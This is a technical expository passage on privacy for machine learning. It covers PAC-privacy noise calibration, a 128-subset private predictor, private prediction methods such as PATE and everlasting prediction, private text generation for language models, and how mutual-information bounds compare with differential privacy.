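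To use the inequality, an owner has to know how much information a release carries, which is hard to compute for a complicated algorithm. An algorithm can reveal exactly which data it used even if its output barely changes when the data change. For example, if every half of a pool has a slightly different average, the exact average identifies the half the owner used. A larger pool makes the leak larger, since there is more to identify. Adding a little noise prevents the leak, because the attacker can no longer read the last decimal places.

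Xiao and Devadas find the right amount by experiment. The owner does not have to analyse the algorithm, only to run it:

1. Draw a possible secret from P_S, for example a random half of the pool.
2. Run the algorithm on it and record the output as a list of d numbers.
3. Repeat this many times with fresh draws.
4. Compute the covariance matrix of the outputs, a table showing how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together.
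5. From this matrix, find the d perpendicular directions along which the outputs vary independently of one another on average, and the variance λ along each.
6. Draw the real secret, run the algorithm on it and add Gaussian noise whose variance in direction i is √λ_i · (√λ_1 + … + √λ_d)/(2B).

The Gaussian noise added in the last step keeps the information within the budget B. If σ_i² is the noise variance in direction i, the information in the release is at most half the sum of ln(1 + λ_i/σ_i²), which is at most half the sum of λ_i/σ_i². The variances from step 6 make the second bound equal to B. Other variances would also meet the budget, but these do so with the least total noise.

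Noise tailored to each direction can total much less than equal noise in every direction. Suppose an output has two numbers that vary independently, with variances 9 and 1, and the budget is 0.5 nats. The square roots of the variances, 3 and 1, add up to 4, so the rule gives noise variances of 12 and 4, a total of 16. Equal noise would need a variance of 10 in each direction, a total of 20. Now add 1,000 numbers that never change. The tailored noise still totals 16, since the rule adds nothing where nothing varies, but equal noise in all 1,002 directions would total 10,020. The total tailored noise therefore depends on how much the output varies rather than on its length.

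When there are too many possible secrets to try them all, the owner can only estimate the covariance. Xiao and Devadas therefore add a safety margin to the noise, and their guarantee then holds with a confidence the owner can choose. More runs allow a smaller margin or a higher confidence. Their direction-by-direction rule also requires the main variances to be clearly different. If they are not, the owner must add equal noise in every direction.

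Randomness inside the algorithm is another complication. Neural networks trained from different random starting points can make similar predictions with very different weights, and a simulation would count those differences as variation. A second procedure in the paper matches outputs from different starting points before comparing them, but it requires more noise. *PAC-Private Algorithms* (Sridhar, Xiao and Devadas, 2024) addresses the same problem by putting outputs into a standard form. For example, a clustering algorithm may return the same clusters in a different order on each run, and sorting them removes this variation, which is unrelated to the data.

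Sridhar and her co-authors also made the calibration faster. Their version fixes a set of directions in advance and estimates only the variance along each one, instead of the full covariance matrix, according to *Residual-PAC Privacy* (2025). It needs about a tenth as many runs, according to MIT News' *New method efficiently safeguards sensitive AI training data*. The researchers applied it to four standard methods, including random forests and support vector machines, and found that regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely, reduced the noise they had to add.

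This supports what may be the most attractive part of the case, the link between privacy and performance on new data. "Stable algorithms are easier to privatize," Sridhar and colleagues write, and stable algorithms also tend to do better on new data. Sridhar told MIT News that an owner who makes an algorithm perform well in a variety of settings can "essentially get privacy for free". Xiao and Devadas prove that limiting the attacker's ability to identify the whole dataset also limits the average gap between performance on the training data and performance on new data. The converse is false, because the exact average can be an excellent estimate for new data and still identify the subset. An accurate model is therefore likely to need less noise, but the owner still has to add it.

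The paper calls its noise levels conservative, although Xiao described the noise to Zewe as optimal, in the sense that with any less "all bets could be off". The paper shows that when the aim is to protect one individual, its noise levels can be far above the true minimum. For the average of normally distributed values, the rule adds noise even at privacy budgets where the exact average would have been safe.

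### The examples from 2023

One of the two tests in the 2023 version of Xiao and Devadas's paper was to publish the average image of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs, each made up of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. The owner includes each photograph with probability 1/2 and releases the sum divided by 30,000. For a budget of 1 nat, calibrated noise with an average length of 0.28 was enough. A worst-case bound for the same budget, based on a variant of differential privacy, required 17.7, or 63 times as much. The comparison was fairly generous to the worst-case bound, since it used the known sensitivity of an average and the independence of the draws. Without them, the general worst-case bound would require noise of about 2,200.

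The other task was to release the 24,790 weights of a neural network trained to read handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. The owner trained it on 35,000 of the 70,000 images, chosen at random. Noise with an average length of 3.7 met the budget of 1 nat, and accuracy fell from 94.8% to 93.5%. Xiao and Devadas had no sensitivity bound, so they could not give a worst-case figure for comparison.

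A budget of 1 nat is loose by the standards of later work. It exceeds 0.693 nats, so the inequality sets no limit on what an attacker can learn about one particular person's membership. The inequality does limit an attacker trying to name the whole CIFAR-10 subset to about one success in 40,000 attempts. Because the owner drew the photographs independently, the information about each one adds up to at most 1 nat over all 60,000, which limits the average success rate of membership inference to about 50.3%. The examples show that calibrated noise can be small, but they do not show strong protection for every individual.

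### A predictor built from 128 subsets

In 2026, Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas applied the method to predictions instead of weights. Their design reduces the number of possible secrets to 128, which removes the need to estimate the covariance.

The owner prepares 128 overlapping subsets from a pool of records, placing each record in exactly 64 of them, chosen at random. The owner trains one model on each subset, then secretly picks one subset at random and keeps that choice for as long as the service runs. If the owner picked a new subset for every query, almost every record would soon have been used at least once, and an attacker could guess "used" for every record and nearly always be right.

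When a query arrives, the owner handles it as follows:

1. All 128 models classify the input. Each hard label becomes a vector with a 1 for the chosen class and a 0 for every other class.
2. The owner computes the covariance of the 128 vectors and uses the rule above to find the noise for the budget b allowed for one answer.
3. The owner adds the noise to the vector from the secret subset's model.
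4. The owner releases the class with the largest number in the noisy vector.

The answer always comes from the secret subset's model, and the other 127 models affect only the noise. For the first query, all 128 count equally. For later queries, the owner weights each model by the probability that it is the secret subset's model, given the answers so far. This keeps the privacy accounting valid when an attacker adapts each query to earlier answers.

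The attacker in this design knows the pool, the list of 128 subsets and the training method, including the random seeds. The owner fixes the seeds so that only the choice of subset is random. An attacker with enough computing power could therefore train all 128 models too. The only unknown is which subset the owner picked, so the guarantee hides whose data was used for training, but not who is in the pool.

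Every record is in half of the subsets, so each person's prior probability of membership is exactly 50%, and the percentages in the table above apply to everyone. An attacker trying to identify the whole subset starts with a 1/128 chance, or 0.78%. With a budget of 2^−8 nats, one answer can raise this to at most 1.7%. Zhu and colleagues chose 128 subsets to keep the starting chance below 1%. Ideally, the secret could be any of the 2^n subsets of a pool of n records, but no owner could train a model on each of them. 128 models are few enough to compute the covariance exactly.

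The training method can be anything that gives the same result each time it runs on the same subset. Unlike with DP-SGD, it can include a search for the best settings without extra privacy loss, as long as the search uses only that subset. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani have since adapted the design to text. They replace the 128 classifiers with 128 small add-ons to one public language model and make a noisy choice of each token, the word or piece of a word that the model writes next.

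### One query with two classes

One consequence of the noise rule is easiest to see with two classes. The figures here are calculated from the published formula for the first query, when all 128 models have equal weight, and do not come from experiments.

Write the two labels as (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let a be the share of the models that choose the less popular one. The 128 vectors vary along only one direction, the line from one label to the other, and their variance along it is λ = 2a(1 − a). The rule therefore adds noise along that line with variance

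λ/(2b) = a(1 − a)/b

If all the models agree, a is zero, so the owner adds no noise and releases the exact label. This leaks no private information, because an attacker who can train the same 128 models already knows the label.

Now suppose one model disagrees with the rest and the budget is 2^−32 nats. With a = 1/128, the noise variance is 127 × 2^18, or about 33 million, so the standard deviation is about 5,770. The owner releases whichever label has the higher score. Without noise the scores differ by 1, and the noise added to that difference has a standard deviation of about 8,160. The released label matches the secret model's label with probability 50.005%, barely better than a coin toss, even though 127 of the 128 models agree.

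Heavy noise is needed even with only one dissenting vote, because the exact label would reveal the secret subset if it were the dissenter's. The chance of that is only 1 in 128, but averaged over all cases, an exact answer still leaks 0.046 nats, nearly 200 million times the budget.

In general, the released label matches the secret model's with probability Φ(√(b/(2a(1 − a)))), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below x. At larger budgets the size of the minority makes a visible difference:

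| Budget in nats | No dissent | 1 dissents | 8 dissent | 64 dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2^−4 | 100% | 97.8% | 76.7% | 63.8% |
| 2^−8 | 100% | 69.2% | 57.2% | 53.5% |
| 2^−12 | 100% | 55.0% | 51.8% | 50.9% |
| 2^−32 | 100% | 50.005% | 50.002% | 50.001% |

At the smallest budget, answers are already random when the models disagree and need no noise when the models are unanimous, so reducing the budget further would hardly change any answers. The smallest budget's effect on overall accuracy therefore depends on how often the models disagree.

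Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani observed the same pattern in generated text. In their experiments, the models all agreed on the token in most positions, and those positions received no noise. Where the models disagreed, the noise changed the chosen token 26% of the time at a budget of 2^−4 nats per token, and 52% of the time at 2^−32. The figure can exceed one half because there are more than two possible tokens.

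Some of the noise at larger budgets may be unnecessary. A noise rule based on variance is exact only when the outputs follow a bell curve, which a choice between two labels does not. *PACZero* (2026), a method for fine-tuning language models, therefore computes the information in a one-bit output directly and can meet the same budget with less noise. This would barely help the contested answer at 2^−32 nats, because when the noise is thousands of times larger than the difference it hides, the variance rule and the exact calculation give almost the same result.

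## Protecting the answers instead of the weights

The 128-subset predictor protects a model's answers but not its weights. Researchers in differential privacy had taken this approach earlier. In 2014 a team that included Cynthia Dwork worked on it for predicting clicks, but the project ended when their laboratory closed. In 2018 Dwork and Feldman developed the idea into a general theory. They argued that an owner who never releases the weights should not have to protect them.

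Private training assumes that an attacker can inspect the model's weights. Flemings, Razaviyayn and Annavaram (2024), in *Differentially Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models*, call this assumption pessimistic, because most commercial language models run in the cloud and customers see only the output. They also object that DP-SGD computes a separate gradient for each record, which makes poor use of hardware built to process records in batches.

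The opposing view is that private training protects every answer without further privacy loss, because answers are post-processing. *Privacy Preserving In-Context-Learning Framework for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a private-prediction method, yet concedes that private fine-tuning incurs privacy loss only during training, while private prediction incurs it for every token. Stemmer (2024), in *Private Truly-Everlasting Robust-Prediction*, says that the resulting limit on queries hinders the acceptance of private prediction, and van der Maaten's 2020 comparison found it inferior when an owner needs many answers. Private training also still protects the training data if someone steals the weights, whereas a guarantee that covers only the answers is then worthless.

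Dwork and Feldman's definition applies the usual (ε, δ) inequality to the complete list of queries and answers exchanged between an attacker and the service. The inequality has to hold for every strategy of choosing queries, including one that bases each query on earlier answers. Any service that runs on privately trained weights satisfies this definition, so private prediction is the weaker requirement. Its value to an owner depends on how much it improves accuracy or reduces the data needed.

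### Splitting the data and voting

The standard method turns ordinary training into private prediction in four steps:

1. Split the records at random into r disjoint subsets, so that each record is in exactly one.
2. Train an ordinary model on each subset, without adding noise.
3. When a query arrives, have each model vote for a class.
4. Choose the answer at random, in such a way that a class with a clear lead almost always wins.

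Changing one record changes one subset and therefore one model. That model may change completely, but it still has only one vote. The owner can therefore bound the sensitivity without analysing the training algorithm. This argument does not apply to the 128-subset predictor, because each record helps to train 64 of its models.

For two classes, Dwork and Feldman choose the answer by a soft majority. If v is the number of votes for class 1 minus the number for class 0, then

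Pr[answer is 1] = e^(εv/2) / (1 + e^(εv/2))

Moving one vote changes v by 2 and the exponent by ε, so it changes the probability of either answer by a factor of at most e^ε. If ε = 1 and 27 models split 20 to 7, the less popular answer has a probability of 0.150%. If one record changes and the split becomes 19 to 8, the probability rises to 0.407%, 2.71 times as large and just within the permitted factor of 2.718. Even if all 27 models agree, the service gives the other answer about once in 730,000 queries, whereas a unanimous vote needs no noise under PAC privacy.

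PATE, which Nicolas Papernot and others introduced in 2017, works with any number of classes. Its name stands for "private aggregation of teacher ensembles", and the teachers are the models trained on the subsets. If n_j is the number of votes for class j, PATE releases

the class j with the largest n_j + Z_j

where each Z_j is fresh random noise. The amount of noise follows from the rule for counts. Changing one record can take a vote from one class and give it to another, so the counts change by at most 2 in total. Laplace noise with b = 2/ε on every count is therefore enough for ε-differential privacy. Picking the largest noisy count is post-processing and adds no privacy loss.

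The 2018 version of PATE uses Gaussian noise and gives no answer when no class has a decisive lead. According to Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani, it also has a finer privacy analysis, in which an answer uses much less of the privacy budget when the teachers strongly agree. However, the resulting ε depends on the private data, and Flemings and colleagues point out that even checking whether it has passed the budget leaks information. They conclude that PATE does not satisfy Dwork and Feldman's definition.

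Splitting the data makes each model less accurate than one trained on all of it. To reach an error of a on a single query, Dwork and Feldman use r = 6 ln(4/a)/ε models, rounded up, each with an error of at most a/4. At most 3a/4 of inputs are then misclassified by a third or more of the models. On every other input, the correct class leads by at least r/3 votes and the random choice picks a wrong class with probability at most a/4, so the total error is at most a. For a = 5%, this takes 27 models at ε = 1 and 263 at ε = 0.1. Each model needs enough data of its own to reach an error of a/4, so at ε = 0.1 the owner needs 263 times as much data as for one such model.

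This calculation assumes that some rule in the chosen class labels every input correctly. Without that assumption, the models may split almost evenly on many inputs, and a majority vote can be less accurate than a single model. For this case, Dwork and Feldman average the votes, add Laplace noise to the average and use the result as the probability of answering 1. In their analysis, the data requirement grows as 1/a³ instead of 1/a, so halving the error takes eight times as much data.

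### What theory says is gained

In learning theory, the difficulty of an ordinary learning problem depends on the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class of rules from which the learner chooses. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. *Differentially Private PAC Learning* (Joseph, 2020) gives threshold functions as an example. A threshold function answers 1 for every number above some cut-off and 0 for every number below it, like a rule that flags patients whose blood pressure exceeds a limit. Thresholds can label any single number either way, but no threshold can assign 1 to the smaller of two numbers and 0 to the larger, so their VC dimension is 1.

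Without privacy, the number of examples needed is roughly proportional to the VC dimension d, however many values the inputs can take. The same is true of private prediction. The voting method needs about d/(εa) examples for one query, ignoring logarithmic factors. Dwork and Feldman proved that no DP prediction method can do substantially better for every distribution of the data, even when δ is as large as ε/3.

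DP learning that outputs a model can need far more examples. For inputs that are whole numbers from 1 to N, the number of examples needed to learn a threshold grows in proportion to log N when δ = 0. When δ is positive, it grows at least as fast as log\* N, the number of times one must take the logarithm of N before the result is 1 or less. Over the real line, where there is no largest N, private learning of thresholds is impossible.

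The records may be concentrated in any small stretch of the domain, and a useful published cut-off has to fall inside that stretch, so it reveals where the records are. The service can answer a single query without publishing a cut-off. Dwork and Feldman's method for thresholds sorts the training examples and goes through those below the query in increasing order. It starts with a probability of 1/2 for the answer 1, then raises the probability by a factor of roughly e^ε for each example labelled 1 and lowers it for each one labelled 0. After every step, it moves the probability back into the range from a to 1 − a if necessary. It then draws the answer using the final probability. For a = 5% and ε = 0.1, their theorem requires 8,854 examples, whether N is a hundred or a trillion.

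The impossibility result matters less in practice than it may seem to, because the size of the domain adds little to the data requirement for numbers stored on a computer when δ is positive. Joseph notes that log\* of the number of atoms in the universe is about 4, and the best upper bound he reports for thresholds with a positive δ grows only as (log\* N)^1.5. The effect of domain size is more noticeable with δ = 0, because log₂ N is 64 for 64-bit numbers.

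For a broad family of problems with a convex loss, earlier work had shown that the data needed for private training grows with the number of weights p, or with √p if δ is positive. Dwork and Feldman showed that private prediction removes this dependence. Their proof uses the known stability of such models. Changing one record changes each prediction only slightly, so a little noise on the prediction hides the change. The proof does not cover neural networks, whose loss is not convex.

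### Query limits and everlasting predictors

All these figures are for one answer. According to Stemmer, a service that answers m queries by the known methods needs about d√m examples, where d is again the VC dimension. Ten thousand answers therefore take about 100 times as much data as one. With a fixed dataset, the service can answer a number of queries at most proportional to the square of the number of records. Once it reaches that limit, the owner has to stop or collect new data.

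The limit is looser if the models usually agree. Dwork and Feldman describe a 2018 result by Bassily, Thakkar and Thakurta for queries drawn from the same distribution as the training data. When each model has an error of at most a, the ε for m answers grows roughly as √(ma) instead of √m. An error of 1% therefore reduces ε about tenfold, apart from a logarithmic factor. An attacker can choose queries on which the models disagree, so this reduction depends on users sending ordinary queries.

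PATE avoids the limit by training a new model, the "student", on protected answers. The owner has the teachers label a set of unlabeled public inputs through the noisy vote, then trains the student on those inputs and labels. Because the labels are already protected, the owner can publish the student or let it answer any number of queries. The privacy loss depends on how many public inputs the teachers label. This method requires suitable public inputs, and its guarantee does not protect the people those inputs are about.

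Naor and others (2023) found a way to continue without public data, which they call private everlasting prediction. Their service learns from the queries it receives. Stemmer outlines the central loop:

1. Split n labelled examples into k = an/d groups, where a is the target error, and fit one rule to each group.
2. Answer about ε²k²/a queries by a noisy majority vote. On most of them the rules agree so strongly that the answer costs almost no privacy.
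3. Treat the answered queries as a new labelled training set, discard the old rules and start again.

The loop can continue if each round labels at least as many examples as it used, which requires starting with about d²/(aε²) examples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For d = 10, a = 5% and ε = 1, this is 2,000 examples. They form 10 groups, which can answer 2,000 queries and so replace the original set. With 4,000 examples, there are 20 groups, which can answer 8,000 queries.

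Naor and others proved that a service must keep changing in some such way to answer unlimited queries, but this has several drawbacks. The size of the initial dataset grows with the square of the VC dimension instead of linearly. Mistakes in one round become training labels in the next, and the steps that keep them from building up make the general method computationally inefficient. Later answers also depend on earlier queries, so the privacy guarantee has to protect the people who ask as well as the people in the original records.

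The most serious drawback for an open service is that the original accuracy guarantee assumes every query comes from the same distribution as the training data. A few queries that do not can ruin the predictor for everyone. Stemmer's version remains accurate when only a fraction γ of the queries come from that distribution and an attacker chooses the rest. It needs roughly 1/(aγ) times as many initial examples, where a is the error. For an error of 5% and γ of 10%, that is about 200 times as many.

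The guarantee covers queries, so δ has to be far below one divided by their total number. In the earlier construction, this meant that the required size of the initial dataset grew slowly with the length of service. Stemmer removes this growth by relaxing the privacy definition. For a few simple classes, such as rectangles with sides parallel to the axes, Stemmer also gives efficient methods that need an amount of data proportional to the number of dimensions. Private training cannot learn these rectangles over the real numbers. No comparable construction exists for neural networks, so everlasting prediction remains a theoretical answer to the query limit.

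### Information in weights and in answers

Mutual information gives a similar comparison. If an attacker chooses queries using only earlier answers and outside knowledge, the answers are a function of the weights and of randomness unrelated to the data. The data processing inequality then gives

I(S; answers) ≤ I(S; weights)

where S is the secret. Answers never carry more information than the weights, but enough of them can carry as much. Suppose that a learner sets its cut-off equal to the smallest training value labelled 1, and that there are a million possible values. Publishing the cut-off reveals one person's value exactly. A single hard label reveals at most one bit. But an attacker who halves the remaining range with each query finds the cut-off after 20 queries, because 2^20 is just over a million.

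Some learners must store a lot of information about their training data in their weights. In 2018 Bassily and others described a simple class of rules for which every learner that minimises its training error must reveal a great deal about its data. Later work measures this with conditional mutual information. The owner starts with n pairs of records, and a fair coin flip for each pair decides which record goes into the training set. The attacker sees all the pairs but not the n coin flips, so the weights can reveal at most n bits about the flips. This is the membership game played on n pairs at once. *An Accuracy–Information Tradeoff for Loss-Difference Conditional Mutual Information* (Yueksel, 2026) cites several proofs that an accurate learner's weights must reveal many of these flips in certain problems.

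Such proofs do not show that the answers reveal the flips too, because the inequality above allows the answers to reveal less than the weights. Yueksel studied an attacker who sees only the difference between the model's losses on the two records of each pair. A service that returns soft labels reveals more than this, since anyone who knows the true labels can compute the losses. The

 learners are linear models with a smooth convex loss, including a form of regularised logistic regression, and have at least as many weights as training records, up to a constant factor. Yueksel proved that for every sufficiently accurate learner of this kind, there is a distribution of data on which the loss differences reveal a constant fraction of the n bits. For these problems, withholding the weights does not prevent a large leak if the service returns exact probabilities.

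A little noise helps considerably. If a is the permitted error above the best possible and the owner adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation τ to each loss difference, the information in the worst case is proportional to

n / (1 + (τ/a)²)

With a = 0.001 and τ = 0.01, this is about 1% of its value without noise. The loss differences that reveal membership are typically about as small as a, so noise can hide them while remaining small compared with the losses. The constants in the theorem are far apart, so it shows how the leak scales but can't be used to set an owner's budget. It also covers only one noisy observation of each pair, and an attacker who could repeat a query with fresh noise would average the noise away.

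Yueksel also constructed two learners whose weights carry the same information but whose noisy loss differences do not. With a million training records and τ = 0.0001, one learner's loss differences carry at most 300 bits on every distribution in the family, while the other's carry at least 125,000 bits on some distribution. An owner who releases only noisy answers therefore cannot judge the leak from the information in the weights, and has to measure or limit it in the answers.

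### Language models

A language model produces text by repeatedly choosing the next token from a probability distribution over its vocabulary. One protection is to add noise directly to these probabilities, but Flemings and colleagues report that one such method needed an ε of about 60 to be practical. Most later methods start from a public model, which can already produce fluent text, and limit how much private data can change its predictions.

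SubMix (2022) fine-tunes several copies of a public model on disjoint parts of a private text collection. For each token, it mixes their predictions with those of the public model, giving the private copies more weight when their predictions agree. As in the later version of PATE, the privacy loss depends on the data. SubMix can therefore use up its privacy budget before answering the planned number of queries, and its designers had to define a new notion of privacy to allow for this.

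PMixED, the method of Flemings and colleagues, fixes the cost in advance. It divides the budget by the planned number of tokens, which gives a limit on how far each private distribution may be from the public one. For each token it selects a few of the fine-tuned models at random and computes

λ · (private distribution) + (1 − λ) · (public distribution)

for each of them, with λ as large as the limit allows. It then averages the mixtures and draws a token. If the public model gives a word a probability of 2%, a private model gives it 40% and λ is 0.2, the mixture gives it 9.6%. Drawing a token at random is part of ordinary text generation, so the method adds no other noise. The guarantee covers everything in one subset, which can include all the texts of one person.

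Flemings and colleagues tested PMixED with 80 fine-tuned copies of GPT-2, a small language model, for 1,024 predictions at ε = 8. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. On a collection of Wikipedia articles, the public model scored 38.6, ordinary fine-tuning 25.1 and PMixED 32.0, about one point lower than DP-SGD. Increasing the number of predictions to 8,192 raised PMixED's perplexity by 1.6 points.

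PMixED loses most of its gain from the private data over longer runs. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani tested it at an ε of about 1 on a smaller collection of 2,064 records, with at most 32 subsets. Even under the interpretation of the budget more favourable to PMixED, the share of the private models' accuracy improvement that it kept fell from 56% for 100 tokens to 3% for a million, at which point its answers were nearly the same as the public model's. A larger collection might improve these figures, but the decline results from dividing a fixed budget among more tokens.

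Newer methods often skip fine-tuning and put the private texts into the model's prompt. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to synthetic data, gives the general procedure:

1. Distribute the private texts among many parallel prompts, each asking for a similar text.
2. Compute the next-token probabilities for every prompt.
3. Combine them with a differentially private method that selects one token.
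4. Add this token to every prompt and repeat until the text is complete.

The result is a synthetic text that resembles the private ones without depending much on any one of them. If each synthetic text uses its own batch of private texts, one record can affect only one output, so a thousand synthetic texts have the same ε as one. But the owner can produce only as many texts as there are batches. This works well for creating a dataset once, but a service that answers users indefinitely would run out of unused records.

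*Private prediction for large-scale synthetic text generation* (2024) reports producing hundreds of times as much text as an earlier method with a comparable privacy guarantee. Many tokens can be predicted from the language alone, so the method checks privately whether the public model's prediction is close to the private one. If it is, the method uses the public token with no further privacy loss. In highly structured datasets, as few as 20% of the tokens drew on private data.

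Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta (2025), in *InvisibleInk*, reduce the cost of each private token instead. A language model computes a score for every token and turns the scores into probabilities. Their method computes the scores once without any private text and once with each of B private texts. It clips the differences to lie between −C and C, then adds their average to the public scores. General knowledge of the language is already in the public scores, so the differences are small and the clipping does little damage. One private text can change any score by at most C/B. For a text of up to T tokens, drawn at temperature τ (a setting that controls how varied the output is), the privacy loss is

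ρ = TC² / (2B²τ²)

where ρ is the parameter of a variant of differential privacy that converts to ε and δ. With the other settings fixed, a text four times as long needs twice as many private texts for the same guarantee.

Vinod and colleagues generated 1,000 synthetic hospital discharge summaries of up to 500 tokens each, with ε = 10 and δ = 0.000001. Their method needed about an eighth of the computation of the 2024 method to produce text of similar quality. With 8 to 16 model calls per token, their texts scored about 71 to 74 out of 100 for similarity to the real summaries. Text generated without any private summaries scored 68.6, so most of the similarity came from the public model. The guarantee is also loose, because at ε = 10 the ceiling on membership inference is above 99.99%.

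Amin, Avestimehr and colleagues (2025) showed in *Clustering and Median Aggregation Improve Differentially Private Inference* that grouping similar private texts makes better use of the privacy budget. A batch of unrelated texts produces a bland average, while similar texts lead to many of the same tokens. On a collection of news articles at ε = 10, clustering raised the similarity score from 0.633 to 0.692 on a scale from 0 to 1. Amin and colleagues then replaced the average score for each token with the median, which does not move when one text is added or removed if the middle scores coincide. The median gave a similarity of 0.713 with a total ε of 2.5, but that ε depends on the data and on the text produced, so the owner learns it only after generating the text and cannot promise it in advance.

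Other recent work protects particular passages in a prompt. *DP-Fusion* (Thareja, Nakov and colleagues, 2025) runs a model with and without the tokens marked as sensitive and blends the two predictions, keeping the result within a fixed distance of the prediction made without them. At ε = 0 the marked tokens have no influence. The owner has to mark every sensitive token correctly, because the guarantee does not cover the rest of the prompt.

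*Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text* (2026) describes EPSVec, which compares a public model's internal activity on private texts with its activity on texts it generated itself, then clips the differences and adds noise to obtain a single vector. Adding this vector at every generation step steers the model towards text like the private data without changing its weights. The vector satisfies differential privacy, so the owner can use it to generate any number of texts without further privacy loss, just as with privately trained weights.

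## Average leakage against worst-case leakage

Differential privacy and mutual-information privacy can both protect a model's predictions instead of its weights, so an owner who keeps the weights private still has to choose between them. Differential privacy limits what every possible output can reveal, apart from a small allowance δ, whereas a mutual-information budget limits only the average leakage. A small average might hide a severe loss of privacy for one person.

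How well a bound on average leakage protects each person depends on what the average covers. Suppose a model always reveals the membership of one person in a pool of 50,000 and reveals nothing about anyone else. An attacker who guesses about everyone is right 50.001% of the time, so an average over people hides this person's exposure almost completely. PAC privacy limits the information a release carries about the whole secret, rather than an average over people. The release cannot carry more information than that about any one person's membership. With a 50% prior, always revealing a person's membership takes 0.693 nats, so any bound below that rules it out for everyone in the pool.

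A mutual-information budget limits the average leakage over outputs and over the training sets the owner might have drawn. An unlucky output or training set can reveal far more than the average.

### Two releases with the same average

In the earlier example of randomised response, the owner's report about Ada was true 73.1% of the time and carried 0.111 nats of information. Suppose the owner instead publishes her true membership with probability 0.16 and otherwise publishes a blank. Information theorists call this an erasure channel. *Differential Privacy as a Mutual Information Constraint* (Cuff and Yu, 2016) uses a general version of it to compare privacy definitions.

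A blank leaves the attacker's beliefs at 50/50, and a published answer reveals the full 0.693 nats. The average leakage is 0.16 × 0.693 = 0.111 nats, the same as for the randomised report, but the attacker's average success rate is lower, at 0.16 + 0.84/2 = 58%.

The randomised report satisfies differential privacy with ε = 1 and δ = 0, but the new release satisfies it only if δ is at least 0.16, however large ε is. This is because the new release gives the answer "in" with probability 0.16 if Ada is in the data and zero if she is not, and multiplying zero by e^ε still gives zero. A δ of 0.16 is 16,000 times the usual value of 0.00001.

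If a million people each had their own release of this kind, about 160,000 of them would lose their privacy entirely and the rest would lose nothing. With randomised reports, nobody's membership would become certain, but an attacker could guess each person's membership correctly 73.1% of the time. Which is worse depends on what the attacker does with the information. An insurer who raises premiums on suspicion would do more damage with the randomised reports, while a blackmailer who needs proof would prefer the first kind of release.

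### From differential privacy to mutual information

Differential privacy does limit mutual information, under certain conditions. The clearest route is through a variant called zero-concentrated differential privacy, or zCDP, which *Concentrated Differential Privacy* (Bun and Steinke, 2016) develops. It measures the difference between two output distributions P and Q by the Rényi divergence,

D_α(P ‖ Q) = (1/(α − 1)) · ln Σ P(y)^α · Q(y)^(1−α)

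where the sum runs over all outputs y. As α approaches 1, this becomes the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is an average. As α grows, the outputs with the most lopsided probabilities count for more, and in the limit only the worst output matters, as in differential privacy with δ = 0. A procedure satisfies ρ-zCDP if the divergence between its outputs on any two datasets that differ in one record is at most ρα, for every α above 1. Any ε-differentially private procedure satisfies this with ρ = ε²/2. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, added to an output with sensitivity S, gives ρ = S²/(2σ²).

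If the n records in a dataset are independent of one another, the mutual information between the dataset and the output is at most ρn nats. Bun and Steinke's proof takes the records one at a time:

1. The total information is the information about the first record, plus the information about the second given the first, and so on. This is the chain rule for mutual information.
2. Because the records are independent, learning the value of one record does not change what anyone should believe about the others. Two possible values of that record therefore correspond to datasets that differ in one place only.
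3. By the definition of zCDP with α close to 1, the output distributions for those two values differ by at most ρ. Each record therefore adds at most ρ to the total.

For ε = 0.1, ρ is 0.005, so the output reveals at most 5 nats in total about 1,000 independent records. When the secret is membership and a fair coin flip decides whether each person is included, the limit is about a quarter of that, because the output reveals at most roughly ε²/8 nats about each flip.

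The second step fails if the records are not independent. If all n records are copies of one another, changing one means changing all of them, and zCDP's bound for a group grows with the square of the group's size. The general limit is therefore ρn² nats, or 5,000 nats in this example. Bun and Steinke use this limit mainly to show that no zCDP procedure can produce a release accurate enough to reveal a lot about its data unless ρ or n is large.

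Differential privacy with a positive δ gives no such limit. A procedure that publishes a person's complete record with probability δ, and otherwise publishes nothing, leaks δ · ln N nats on average if the record has N equally likely values. With δ = 0.00001 and a record of a million random bits, such as a compressed medical scan, the average leak is 6.9 nats. δ limits the probability of a failure but not how much the failure reveals. Mutual information depends on both, so it is the stricter measure for rare leaks of very large records.

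### From mutual information back to differential privacy

A small mutual information under one prior does not imply differential privacy with any useful parameters. Suppose the owner draws one of 128 subsets at random and makes an announcement only if the draw is subset 17. The mutual information between the draw and what the owner publishes is 0.046 nats. If the owner instead drew from all subsets of a pool of 20 records and announced only one of them, it would be 0.000014 nats. But differential privacy treats datasets as fixed, so it compares the announced subset directly with one that differs from it in a single record. The owner always makes the announcement for the first and never for the second, so δ would have to be 1.

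*Provable Membership Inference Privacy* (Izzo, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) defines privacy by the average success of membership inference attacks. It proves that for any limit on average success, no matter how strict, some algorithm meets the limit but is not (ε, δ)-differentially private for any finite ε and any δ below 1.

Such examples matter less when the owner chooses the training set by coin flips, as in the 128-subset predictor. The one-in-a-million draw then really does have that probability, whatever we assume about the population. A person in the pool can reasonably accept a risk of that size, just as a person covered by differential privacy accepts δ.

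Cuff and Yu show how to strengthen mutual information until it comes close to differential privacy. Let X_i be record i and Y the output. Their definition requires

I(X_i; Y | all the other records) ≤ v

for every record i and every possible distribution of the data. The condition inside the brackets gives the attacker all the other records, and the requirement that it hold for every distribution removes the dependence on a prior.

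The strength of this definition lies between the two usual forms of differential privacy. A procedure that satisfies ε-differential privacy with δ = 0 satisfies the new definition with v equal to the smaller of ε and ε². A procedure that satisfies the new definition is in turn (0, δ)-differentially private with δ = √(2v). The new definition does not imply differential privacy with δ = 0, because the reveal-or-nothing release has a finite v but is not differentially private with δ = 0.

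(ε, δ)-differential privacy also limits v, but only if either each record or the output has a finite number of possible values. The limit weakens as that number grows, for the reason the medical scan illustrates. This weakening is not a problem for membership, which has only two possible values.

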